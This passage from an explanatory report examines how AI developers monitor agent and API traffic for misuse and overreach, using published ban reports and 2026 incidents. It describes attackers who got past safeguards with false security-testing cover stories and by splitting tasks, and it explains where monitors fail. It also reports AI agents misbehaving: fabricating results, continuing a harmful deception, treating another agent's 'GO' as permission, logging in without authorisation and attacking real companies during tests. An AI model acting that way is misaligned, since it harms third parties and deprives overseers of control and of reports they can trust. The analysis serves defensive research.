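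| Phishing and advertising fraud | Not for one message, but more so for thousands | Sometimes; a staff training exercise can look the same | Partly |
| Breaking into a network | No, because only the permission is false | Only if the attacker is careless | Only by blocking authorised testers too |
| An agent destroying data by mistake | Nobody is telling a false story | No, because nobody intends harm | No, because deleting files is ordinary work |

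A developer can act on the text with some confidence in cases involving weapons or extortion. But the developer needs information from outside the text to judge network break-ins and accidental damage, which are central risks for agents with access to real computers.

### What extra observation can settle

Developers, customers and outside researchers can supply that information in several ways. Each way helps with some of the four open facts from the Northfield example.

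| Source of information | Permission | Real or practice system | True or invented result | Action carried out or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and purpose checks | Makes it more likely | No | No | No |
| Tools that the developer hosts | No | Only for the hosted machine | Only for what happens on the hosted machine | Yes, on the hosted machine |
| The customer's review of tool calls | The customer knows, but the developer doesn't | Same | Same | Same |
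| Records signed by an outside service | No | Only if the developer trusts the service | Shows what the service returned | Yes, for calls to that service |
| Reports from victims | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, but afterwards |

#### Identity checks and declared purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic both give vetted customers more freedom to do security work. OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. Applicants for its Daybreak access prove who they are and describe their professional use. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the basic approval, Daybreak Blue, covers only a named person or service and a particular account, project, model and product. The more specialised Daybreak Red needs separate approval.

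Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, with access to Claude Mythos models in each. Mythos 5.2 has no general release: Anthropic provides it to a set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The tiers differ in what they allow and in what applicants must show:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as responding to intrusions and analysing malicious software. Individuals verify their identity with a government ID, and organisations also provide their registration details.
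- **Red Team Access** covers authorised penetration testing, for organisations only. An in-house team must show evidence of its security programme and its work, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm needs a recognised accreditation or similar proof.
- **Specialized Access** covers tests of systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

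Bayes' rule shows why vetting helps. If 60% of real testers and 2% of thieves pass the checks, passing divides the odds of a break-in by 30. In the Northfield example, the odds fall from 1:49 to 1:1,470, even though the transcript still doesn't show whether the customer is a tester or a thief. For a customer who hasn't passed, the odds rise to about 1:20.

A developer learns about the customer by vetting, but not about each job. Anthropic's listed requirements don't include sending the company the written permission for every new test. An approved team could attack a system outside its contract, and the text might look the same as that of a permitted test. OpenAI's Trusted Access controls who may use a model, but OpenAI says "it doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope." Its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the checks are "not expected to prevent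 all potential misuse".

A thief can also take over an approved account, so both companies have tightened their login rules. Since September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's programme have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic doesn't allow API keys in its two higher tiers, so a thief can't use a stolen key to access them.

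When a product resells access, the developer also doesn't know who the end user is. Anthropic requires separate approval before a vetted firm can use the programme for its own clients. It doesn't yet accept applications for products in which those clients can prompt the model themselves, so the vetted firm controls what the model is asked to do in the products Anthropic approves.

Anthropic still bans everyone in its programme from certain acts, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. A developer can enforce the ban on extortion largely by reading the text, but to enforce the ban on destroying data, it has to guess whether a command deletes a company's records or clears an old practice machine.

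#### Agents that run on the developer's computers

When the developer hosts the whole agent, it knows which commands ran and what they returned. Managed Agents keeps the full history of events, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, so Anthropic doesn't have to rely on a customer's edited version of the run. On a machine that OpenAI hosts, outgoing network access is open by default, but the customer can restrict it to a list of named hosts or turn it off.

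With the network off, the developer can be confident that the agent's commands didn't reach anyone else's computer. It still can't check the material the customer put in. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer uploads a file with the numbers 10, 20 and 30, and the agent adds them. OpenAI can verify that the total is 60, but not where the three numbers came from. The customer can also download the output and use it elsewhere.

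If the agent has network access, it can log in to an outside database. The developer then knows that the login took place, but can't tell from the connection whether the owner agreed to it or whether the records are real.

Many companies want their agents to work on their own machines, where their files are. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an option in which Anthropic still runs the agent loop but the customer runs the tools. The developer then has a reliable record of what the model wrote and received, but doesn't directly know whether the tool results are true.

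#### Review by the customer

The customer usually knows which systems its agent may touch, so OpenAI tells customers doing security work to check each proposed tool call against the approved scope before running it. OpenAI also tells them to refuse unauthorised calls, hold ambiguous ones for a person to approve, and stop the agent if the reviewer is unavailable. OpenAI's agent software can pause a run until the customer approves or rejects a call.

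The check has to be in the software that runs the tools. Telling the model in the prompt to test only one server isn't enough, according to *Agentic Security*. The model may ignore that instruction by chance, lose track of it in a long context, or follow a contrary instruction hidden in the material it reads.

Review of this kind can stop an honest customer's agent from going too far. Northfield could have blocked the command to delete its backups until someone had checked the off-site copies. But review doesn't protect the developer from a malicious customer, because that customer decides which calls to approve. The developer also doesn't see the review unless the customer reports it, and a customer can fake a report as easily as a tool result.

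#### Signed records of tool results

A digital signature can show who produced a record and whether anyone has changed it since, but its value depends on who holds the signing key.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call. The receipt includes the tool's name, the time, and two short codes, one computed from the input and one from the output. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened. But the customer runs the software and holds the key, so a customer who wanted to deceive the developer could sign a false result.

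*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) moves the key to the service that receives the agent's call. If the agent asks a bank to make a payment, the bank signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and adds it to a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge the bank's signature, so the receipt would settle whether the bank received the call and what it answered. The developer would still need the owner's cooperation to read the receipt.

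Figuera acknowledges three gaps. An agent that doesn't call a participating service leaves no receipt, services can collude with whoever runs the agent, and services have little reason to adopt the system. Two more gaps matter for Northfield. The firm owns db-03, so a receipt signed by that server would again come from the customer's side. A signature also doesn't prove permission. A bank will sign a receipt for a payment even if it was made with a stolen password.

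Like receipts, other ways of overseeing AI models depend on cooperation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and found that commercial systems already provide the technical basis for 15 of them. But this holds only if the company that serves the model or builds it into a product cooperates and the user isn't highly capable. In the hardest cases for API monitoring, the customer doesn't cooperate.

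#### Reports from victims

The developer most needs to know that someone entered the system and that nobody had permission to, and the system's owner can supply both facts. If Northfield reported a break-in at the time of the agent's run, that report would change the likelihood ratio far more than any closer reading of the transcript could.

The developer still has to connect the report to an account, which means bridging the observability gap that Chocron and colleagues describe. Times, network addresses and machine names can help match the two. Matching them is harder if the attacker's scaffold relayed commands through other computers or used models from several developers.

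Victims can report harm only after it happens, and many never do, because they may not notice an intrusion or may not know that an AI agent carried it out. The absence of complaints about a run is therefore very weak evidence that the run was harmless.

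## What have developers learned from misuse found in real traffic?

The main public evidence of what monitoring catches outside tests comes from developers' reports on accounts they have banned. Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed. According to its *Threat Intelligence*, its leads come from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. The reports often don't say which source led to a case or how long the misuse had been going on. The source matters when judging the monitors, because they may have missed a case that began with an outside tip.

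### Extortion of at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

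The criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions claiming that the work was network security testing under official support contracts. That file and the first scans would have given a monitor little evidence that the claim was false. Much stronger evidence appeared later, after the data had been stolen, when Claude analysed the victims' financial data to set the ransom amounts and then wrote the ransom notes. A security tester would rarely need to do either.

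Anthropic doesn't say what first raised suspicion, when the campaign began or whether any victim paid. Its response suggests that its existing monitors were not well suited to this kind of attack. The company started building a classifier specifically for such attacks, and a second detection method so that its standard enforcement process would pick up similar behaviour.

The same report includes a case in which the text of the requests was almost useless as evidence, because they were mostly for ordinary programming and the fraud lay in who was asking. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, in a scheme to earn money for the regime despite sanctions. About 61% of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, and another 26% was other programming. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting and then found more by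 exchanging intelligence with partners.

### An espionage agent that overstated its results

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and it was helping with defensive testing.

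Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It doesn't say how long detection took, only that the cover story worked for long enough to launch the campaign. After detecting the attack, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Accounts it had not yet found could presumably keep working during that time.

When it was most active, the group sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. From this pace and other patterns in the traffic, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The estimate is uncertain because Anthropic couldn't observe work that the operators did without Claude. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.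 A fast request rate shows that a program is in control, but many harmless agents are just as fast.

Claude's accounts of the attacks were unreliable. According to Anthropic, it "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work and presented public information as critical discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything it told them.

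Developers can't rely on a model's own summaries to count successful break-ins. In the attacks that Anthropic investigated, a count based on Claude's summaries would have been too high. A statement such as "I now have administrator access" may be false even when the scaffold is honest and the target is real. The raw tool results are better evidence, provided that the developer can trust the scaffold. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets. It notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, but it doesn't explain how it confirmed the intrusions.

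#### What outsiders could check

Anthropic has high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attacks, calls the group a "likely" China-linked actor. Anthropic's report contains no evidence for the attribution and names no victims. It also leaves out the network addresses and file details that other security teams could use to look for the same attackers.

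*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* describes how independent researchers questioned whether the attack was as automated and unprecedented as Anthropic claimed. In PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, one critic asks why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users get stonewalled. The critic misread the figure, which is the AI's estimated share of the work, not the share of requests it obeyed. But the sceptics had good reason to want more evidence, because nobody outside Anthropic could recalculate the figure from the report.

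In a 2026 threat report, Google describes a criminal with a zero-day exploit, a program that attacks a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. Google believes that the criminal developed the exploit with AI and planned to use it against many targets, and says that its own discovery of the exploit may have prevented those attacks. The word "believes" suggests that Google inferred the role of AI from the exploit and had no record of a model writing it. A developer reading API traffic, by contrast, starts with the model's output.

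### Fast and slow detection in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of models. The information about detection is more complete for some cases than for others.

| Case | First lead | Duration given |
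|---|---|---|
| A grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A biology classifier blocked the request | None; the classifier blocked every exchange about the application |
| Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic | A tip from an outside investigative project, All Eyes on Wagner | None |
| Fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics | A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own platform | None |
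| Research on adapting bird flu to mammals | Not stated | Several weeks |
| Hacking of European political parties and media with stolen API keys | Not stated | A month |
| Hacking attempts against roughly 50 organisations | Not stated | At least a month for one part |

#### A block on the first request

In the chikungunya case, one request was enough for a classifier to block the exchanges. Anthropic investigated further because of the applicant's link to a military research institute, and only then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

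Blocking the request also didn't stop the research. The platform's developer built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse, and Anthropic couldn't see that model's answers. After the bans in May, Claude still helped edit the project's later papers, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function, although the original proposal had aimed at a gain of function.

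#### Weeks of bird flu research

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic judges that Claude mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design. The classifiers kept the researcher from getting the most capable help, but a user who stays on less guarded models can continue for much longer before anyone notices.

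#### Roughly 50 targets

The group that targeted roughly 50 organisations left a lot of evidence in the text of its traffic. Its lead agent divided the work among many other agents, and it saved target lists, stolen login details and instructions between sessions. Some of the agents kept working while their owners were away. Anthropic identified two of the operators as university students in China. Anthropic doesn't say which part of this activity it noticed first, or how many organisations the group had already attacked by then.

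Anthropic describes serious breaches at an education company and a retailer. It also says the group retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, but elsewhere it says the group's hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China. The records may have come from one of the automated workflows, though Anthropic doesn't explain the discrepancy.

In one month, a workflow that examined network equipment produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-day findings. "Possible" is a sensible qualifier because Claude often overstated its results in the 2025 campaign. The group ran its own laboratory tests on another set of flaws, in a security product, so Anthropic had some evidence for those beyond the model's claims, though it came from the attackers.

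#### A month on stolen keys

One person carried out the attacks on European political parties, using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The attacker switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic, which may help explain why the campaign could run for a month. The attacker gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets.

#### When attackers report the outcome themselves

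A user may also tell the model what happened in the world. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, test-fired one, and returned within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic learned about the test from the group's messages, without a victim or a partner reporting it.

This evidence is probably more reliable than a claim of authorisation, because an engineer who describes a failed test incorrectly gets useless advice, while a thief benefits from lying about permission. Anthropic still couldn't see the whole weapons programme, and it has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service.

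### A fraud that no single exchange revealed

Anthropic reported that a Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps, which advertised their service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people.

The studio's system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app. It told the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to avoid video calls. An app whose users know they are talking to an AI could use the same instructions to keep a character believable, so they were not clear evidence of fraud. The deception depended on what the dating apps told their users, and the money came from selling them more messages. Anthropic writes that neither was visible in any individual exchange.

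In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued in character anyway. Some of these users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. A monitor that read the reasoning could have flagged those few cases, but Claude responded in character in nearly all the sampled exchanges.

The studio also used other developers' models, one to suggest replies for the real people it paid to appear on the apps and another to produce profile pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with those developers because each had seen only part of the operation. Anthropic doesn't say how it first found the studio, but it says its general account checks often catch users of the same reselling networks.

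### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

When a company copies a stronger model by training its own on that model's answers, the volume of traffic is better evidence than the content, because each request can look ordinary. This method, called distillation, is common and legitimate when the stronger model's owner allows it.

Since its first accusations in February 2026, Anthropic has attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese AI developers. The largest, which it ties to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. A fixed instruction in the requests made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Unrelated customers are unlikely to add the same unusual instruction to millions of requests.

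Volume can be hard to notice in a single account. The averages below assume that each company spread its requests evenly:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, over 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

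An agent that makes 40 tool calls sends more requests in one run than the average Xiaomi or Moonshot account sent in a day. A limit on each account's traffic might therefore catch some of Alibaba's accounts but would miss most of the other companies' accounts. The developer has to link the accounts to see their combined volume.

Moonshot's traffic was especially hard to recognise because real people had written the requests for ordinary purposes. These users thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, but Moonshot secretly forwarded their requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. It also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. One user, an engineer at a large state-owned company, revealed internal code and working login details. Anthropic's monitors could have classified every such request correctly without detecting that Moonshot was copying the model.

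A company can also obtain Claude's answers without sending any requests. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other services. Anthropic received the original requests, but those requests would not show that someone later sold the answers.

The campaigns continued on a large scale even after Anthropic had strong evidence. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic doesn't say how long passed between the first suspicious request and the first ban, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 151 million resulted from slow detection and how much from Alibaba replacing banned accounts.

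Anthropic is highly confident in its attributions, but the account records behind them are not public. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that three US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation in the same week. The accusation supports the general claim, though the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the developers.

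### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Individual cases can't show what most misuse looks like. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

They extracted the attackers' methods from a written summary of what each account had done and matched them to ATT&CK, MITRE's standard list of hacking techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. The median account used 16 techniques.

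They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the observed or potential harm. A traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. The researchers added the parts instead so that an account that had built working malware would remain a concern even when they had no evidence of a victim. Addition suits a developer that rarely sees the harm itself, but it also means a high score doesn't show that an attack succeeded.

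| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts that used Claude to develop malware | 560 of 832, or 67% |
| Accounts that used it to move through a victim's network | 54 of 832, or 6.5% |
| Average risk score of those 54 accounts | 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall |
| Accounts that misused Claude Code | 80% |
| Accounts with medium risk or higher, first six months | 33.5% |
| Accounts with medium risk or higher, last six months | 56.1% |

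The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The 2025 espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them because its agent carried out long sequences of techniques with little supervision. A monitor that judges risk by counting suspicious techniques could therefore underestimate such an account.

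The high share of Claude Code makes the results less useful for judging API monitoring, because Anthropic can follow whole sessions of its own agent. Misuse through customers' agents may be less common, or just harder to find and describe in enough detail.

#### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The rise in medium- and higher-risk accounts may partly reflect better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. We can work out how much detection would have had to change to explain the whole rise. An account enters the data only if Anthropic finds it, bans it and knows enough about it to list its techniques. If the chance of this differs by risk level, then

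observed odds = true odds × (chance for a higher-risk account / chance for a low-risk account)

The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts in the data rose from 0.50 (33.5/66.5) to 1.28 (56.1/43.9). If the true mix of accounts stayed the same, higher-risk accounts must have become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the data, relative to low-risk ones.

That change is large but possible. Anthropic improved its hacking classifiers after the espionage campaign, which it discovered around the start of the second six months. The researchers also see a real change in attackers' requests, more of which were for work inside a victim's network. For example, techniques for finding user accounts there became 8.9% more common. Better detection could also have contributed to this rise, so the data don't show how much of it was real.

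### The cases nobody has found

The disclosed cases show that monitoring can uncover serious misuse, but not what share of it, because the reports include only cases that developers caught. Developers also choose which of those cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as the "most notable and novel" and says they aren't typical.

Misuse that a developer reports stopping "early" may already have produced a lot of content. Anthropic writes that it disrupted one network of about 70 fake news sites early, before it could build a real audience. By then, the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The harm may have been small, but a monitor meant to stop a model from producing propaganda had missed thousands of chances to do so.

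The reports give some direct evidence of misuse that safeguards missed. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the developer broke the work into smaller sessions. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions and nothing intervened. We know about these failures only because Anthropic eventually found the accounts.

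Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the September report gives no broader figures for the scale of misuse, but finds it more useful than similar reporting from OpenAI because it analyses several campaigns in depth and lists technical details that security teams can search for. That also addresses one of the weaknesses of Anthropic's 2025 espionage report.

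Developers have reasons to publish less about misuse. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warned in response to the report that companies will stop sharing such cases unless someone encourages or requires them to. A company that reports a hundred cases may look less safe than one that reports none, even if the second company didn't look for any.

#### How to estimate what monitors miss

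A developer could estimate the number of missed cases by comparing two ways of finding misuse, such as its own monitors and tips from outside. Suppose that its monitors find 60 harmful campaigns in a year, while victims and partners report 20. If 12 campaigns are on both lists, the monitors found 12 of the 20 reported from outside, or 60%. If that rate holds for all campaigns, the total is

60 × 20 / 12 = 100

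The two lists contain 68 different campaigns, so about 32 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals.

The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a campaign more likely to be on the other. But a noisy attack may alert both the victim and the developer, which would make the monitors look better than they are. The developer also has to record whether its monitors had flagged an account before the tip arrived. The tips about the Central African Republic and Kenya could be used in the estimate, but Anthropic doesn't say whether its monitors had already flagged either account.

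Developers could also estimate the rate of misuse from random samples. If reviewers examine 10,000 randomly chosen agent runs and find no misuse, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, using a standard 95% limit. A service with a million runs a day could still have up to 300 harmful runs daily. The estimate would also leave out any misuse that looks legitimate in the text of the run.

Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Reviewing a fixed group over a fixed period is more informative than selecting striking cases, but this review left out users whom Anthropic hadn't linked to those institutions.

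A developer can also plant known cases to measure its monitors' recall under live conditions. Its testers would imitate attacks through ordinary customer accounts, without warning the people who run the monitors, and count how many the monitors catch. This measures recall only for attacks the testers think of, so the developer should keep adding cases from outside tips.

Outside investigators could check all these figures without making customers' data public. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate incidents in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. METR will have access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. A similar agreement for customer misuse would need to cover a random sample of flagged and unflagged traffic as well as the published cases, or the investigators could check only what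 Anthropic had already found.

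## Can the same monitoring catch an agent that exceeds its instructions?

An agent can do harm that neither its customer nor its end user wanted. Suppose Northfield's maintenance agent copies the firm's customer records to an outside server. The same copy could come about in three ways:

| What happened | Who wanted the copy | What a monitor has to check | Who should hear about it |
|---|---|---|---|
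| Misuse: a user told the agent to steal the records | The user | Whether the request and the action break the developer's rules | The developer, and Northfield if the thief is an outsider |
| Injected instruction: a web page contained an order to send the records, and the agent obeyed it | The author of the page | Whose instruction the agent is following | Northfield |
| Overreach: a user asked for a backup, and the agent chose an outside server by itself | Nobody | Whether Northfield permitted the action | Northfield |

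Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes the last two cases: agents that misread what a user wants and agents that attackers target with injected text. Northfield is a victim in both. It would want an alert immediately, because it can check whether anyone approved the copy and can cut off the agent's access. A thief who received the same alert would learn that someone was watching.

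The customer can be a victim of misuse too, for example when a thief uses its stolen API key.

### Instruction, permission and action

The developer's rules on misuse are broadly the same for most customers, but permissions differ from one customer to the next. So within each run, a monitor for overreach has to compare the agent's tool calls with the user's instruction (the result they asked for, such as free disk space) and the customer's permission (the means they allow, such as deleting files that have a second copy).

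Checking whether an action serves the instruction isn't enough to catch overreach, because actions that exceed an instruction usually serve it too. In the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude worked only on its assigned exercise but attacked real companies to complete it.

We can state the difficulty more exactly. Let P be the set of actions that the customer really permits at a given moment, and W the set that the text in the traffic seems to permit. An action is overreach if it lies outside P, but the monitor has only W to go on. It can therefore make two kinds of mistake even if it reads perfectly:

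- The action is in W but not in P, and the monitor misses the overreach.
- The action is in P but not in W, and the monitor raises a false alarm.

Customers can bring W closer to P by writing their limits down. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers of its less guarded models to name the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network in every prompt, and to give their monitor the same information. Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a monitor can compare an action with a rule. "You do not have internet access" only describes the surroundings, so if it is wrong, an agent that goes online hasn't broken any stated rule.

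Northfield's system prompt lets the agent delete files that have a second copy, but does not mention passwords, outside servers or other people's accounts. Much of W is therefore the monitor's estimate of what a reasonable firm would allow.

The monitor also has to check who gave a permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that left messages for one another on an improvised message board while they attacked Hugging Face. One agent considered running code on Hugging Face's systems but reasoned that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. The first agent overreached, but the case also resembles an injected instruction because no user wrote the "permission". A monitor that treated every approval in the history as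 genuine would have accepted it.

### One failure that shows in the text and one that doesn't

Suppose a Northfield user asks the agent to free space on two servers, db-03 and db-04. The agent deletes old backups on db-03. The user then writes, "Stop. Don't delete anything else until I've checked the off-site copies." The agent's next reply contains a command to delete the backups on db-04.

Here the user's message removes deletion from both P and W at once. The instruction, the change in permission and the action all appear in one request and its reply, so a monitor can catch the violation by comparing the new tool call with the latest user message. If the monitor runs before the developer releases the reply, it can stop the command from reaching the scaffold.

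A monitor can't treat every action after a stop instruction as a violation, because an agent may need one more command to stop safely, for example to end a process it started earlier. The stop may also never reach the developer. If the user presses a stop button in Northfield's own software and a fault keeps the scaffold running, the traffic looks like an ordinary job. If the scaffold has replaced the history with a summary that leaves out the stop, neither the model nor a monitor that reads only the current request has a record of it.

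Now suppose Northfield's weekly payroll export has failed, and a user asks the agent to get it running. In a shared folder, the agent finds a script containing the payroll manager's password. It logs in with the password, restarts the export and reports success. The manager had left the password there for her own use and never approved the login.

The traffic contains a sensible task, a password in a file, a login and a good result. It would contain the same text if the manager had told the user that morning to let the agent use her account. The login may be in W, since the prompt doesn't forbid it, but it isn't in P. The developer could flag every use of a password that an agent finds while working, but maintenance software routinely reads passwords from files, so most flags would be false alarms.

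Such a case can still leave evidence. The agent may express doubt in its reasoning, as one of OpenAI's did: "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." The user's reaction may also be evidence. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a method in which reasoning models read real interactions and look for signs in the user's responses that the model has done something wrong. If someone at Northfield later asks the agent why it logged in as the payroll manager, that question is one such sign, but it comes after the login. Many agents also run for hours with nobody there to react.

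### What OpenAI and Anthropic look for

OpenAI and Anthropic now both include overreach in their descriptions of monitoring for customers who don't want the developer to keep their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the risk that an agent departs from the user's intent by "continuing to act after being told to stop". *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system can help identify agents that act beyond their users' intentions, for example by exploiting software flaws to get into internal databases or outside systems.

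In both systems the customer receives the alert, and OpenAI gets only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. This arrangement is well suited to catching overreach, because the customer can compare the action with P, while the developer has only W.

Both companies give examples of overreach that are visible in the text. A stop instruction is part of the traffic, and exploiting a software flaw looks like hacking regardless of who wanted it. It is harder to detect an agent logging in with a valid password that nobody approved it to use, and neither company's description covers that case. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* names "autonomous misbehavior" as a risk of the company's strongest models, but the signals it lists, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and signs of stolen credentials, are evidence of misuse.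 Neither company's announcement gives a recall or false positive rate for detecting overreach.

The companies have said more about monitoring their own agents. Anthropic described its after-the-fact monitoring of internal coding agents in an April risk update and, in more detail, in its August Risk Report. It has since extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of agents. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in a large majority of its internal coding work.

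In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that their live monitoring didn't cover all tests. OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic writes that its security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Monitoring an internal agent is also easier than monitoring a customer's, since the developer can ask its own staff what they allowed.

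### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

The best-documented incidents all happened in training or testing:

| Incident | Where the agent ran | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into three organisations | In or through a testing partner's environment | Anthropic, in a later review of transcripts | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |
| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet | In a test by the UK AI Security Institute | The institute reported it | Not stated |
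| OpenAI research models attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's research systems | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | OpenAI's alert came 8 days after the first break-in |
| An OpenAI research model entered an Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI's training and evaluation systems | OpenAI, in a later review | About 8 weeks |

None of these agents belonged to an ordinary customer, but customers' agents don't necessarily behave better. The companies knew what they had asked for in their own tests and could go back and read the full transcripts. If a customer's agent exceeds its instructions in the same way, perhaps nobody will review what it did.

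#### Three break-ins during hacking exercises

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and Claude had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner Irregular. The prompt also didn't limit where Claude could look.

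In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and found a real company whose website had the same name. It attacked the company, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional firm's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems.

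The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and had found all three by the next day. Of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, six contained the break-ins, or about one in 23,500. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate would have flagged about 1,400 harmless runs for review along with those six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything, so waiting for victims to report the break-ins would have failed here.

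#### Did the models take real systems for a test?

Claude mostly did, though each model responded differently when evidence to the contrary appeared:

- Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise anyway. It didn't stop in any of them.
- Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
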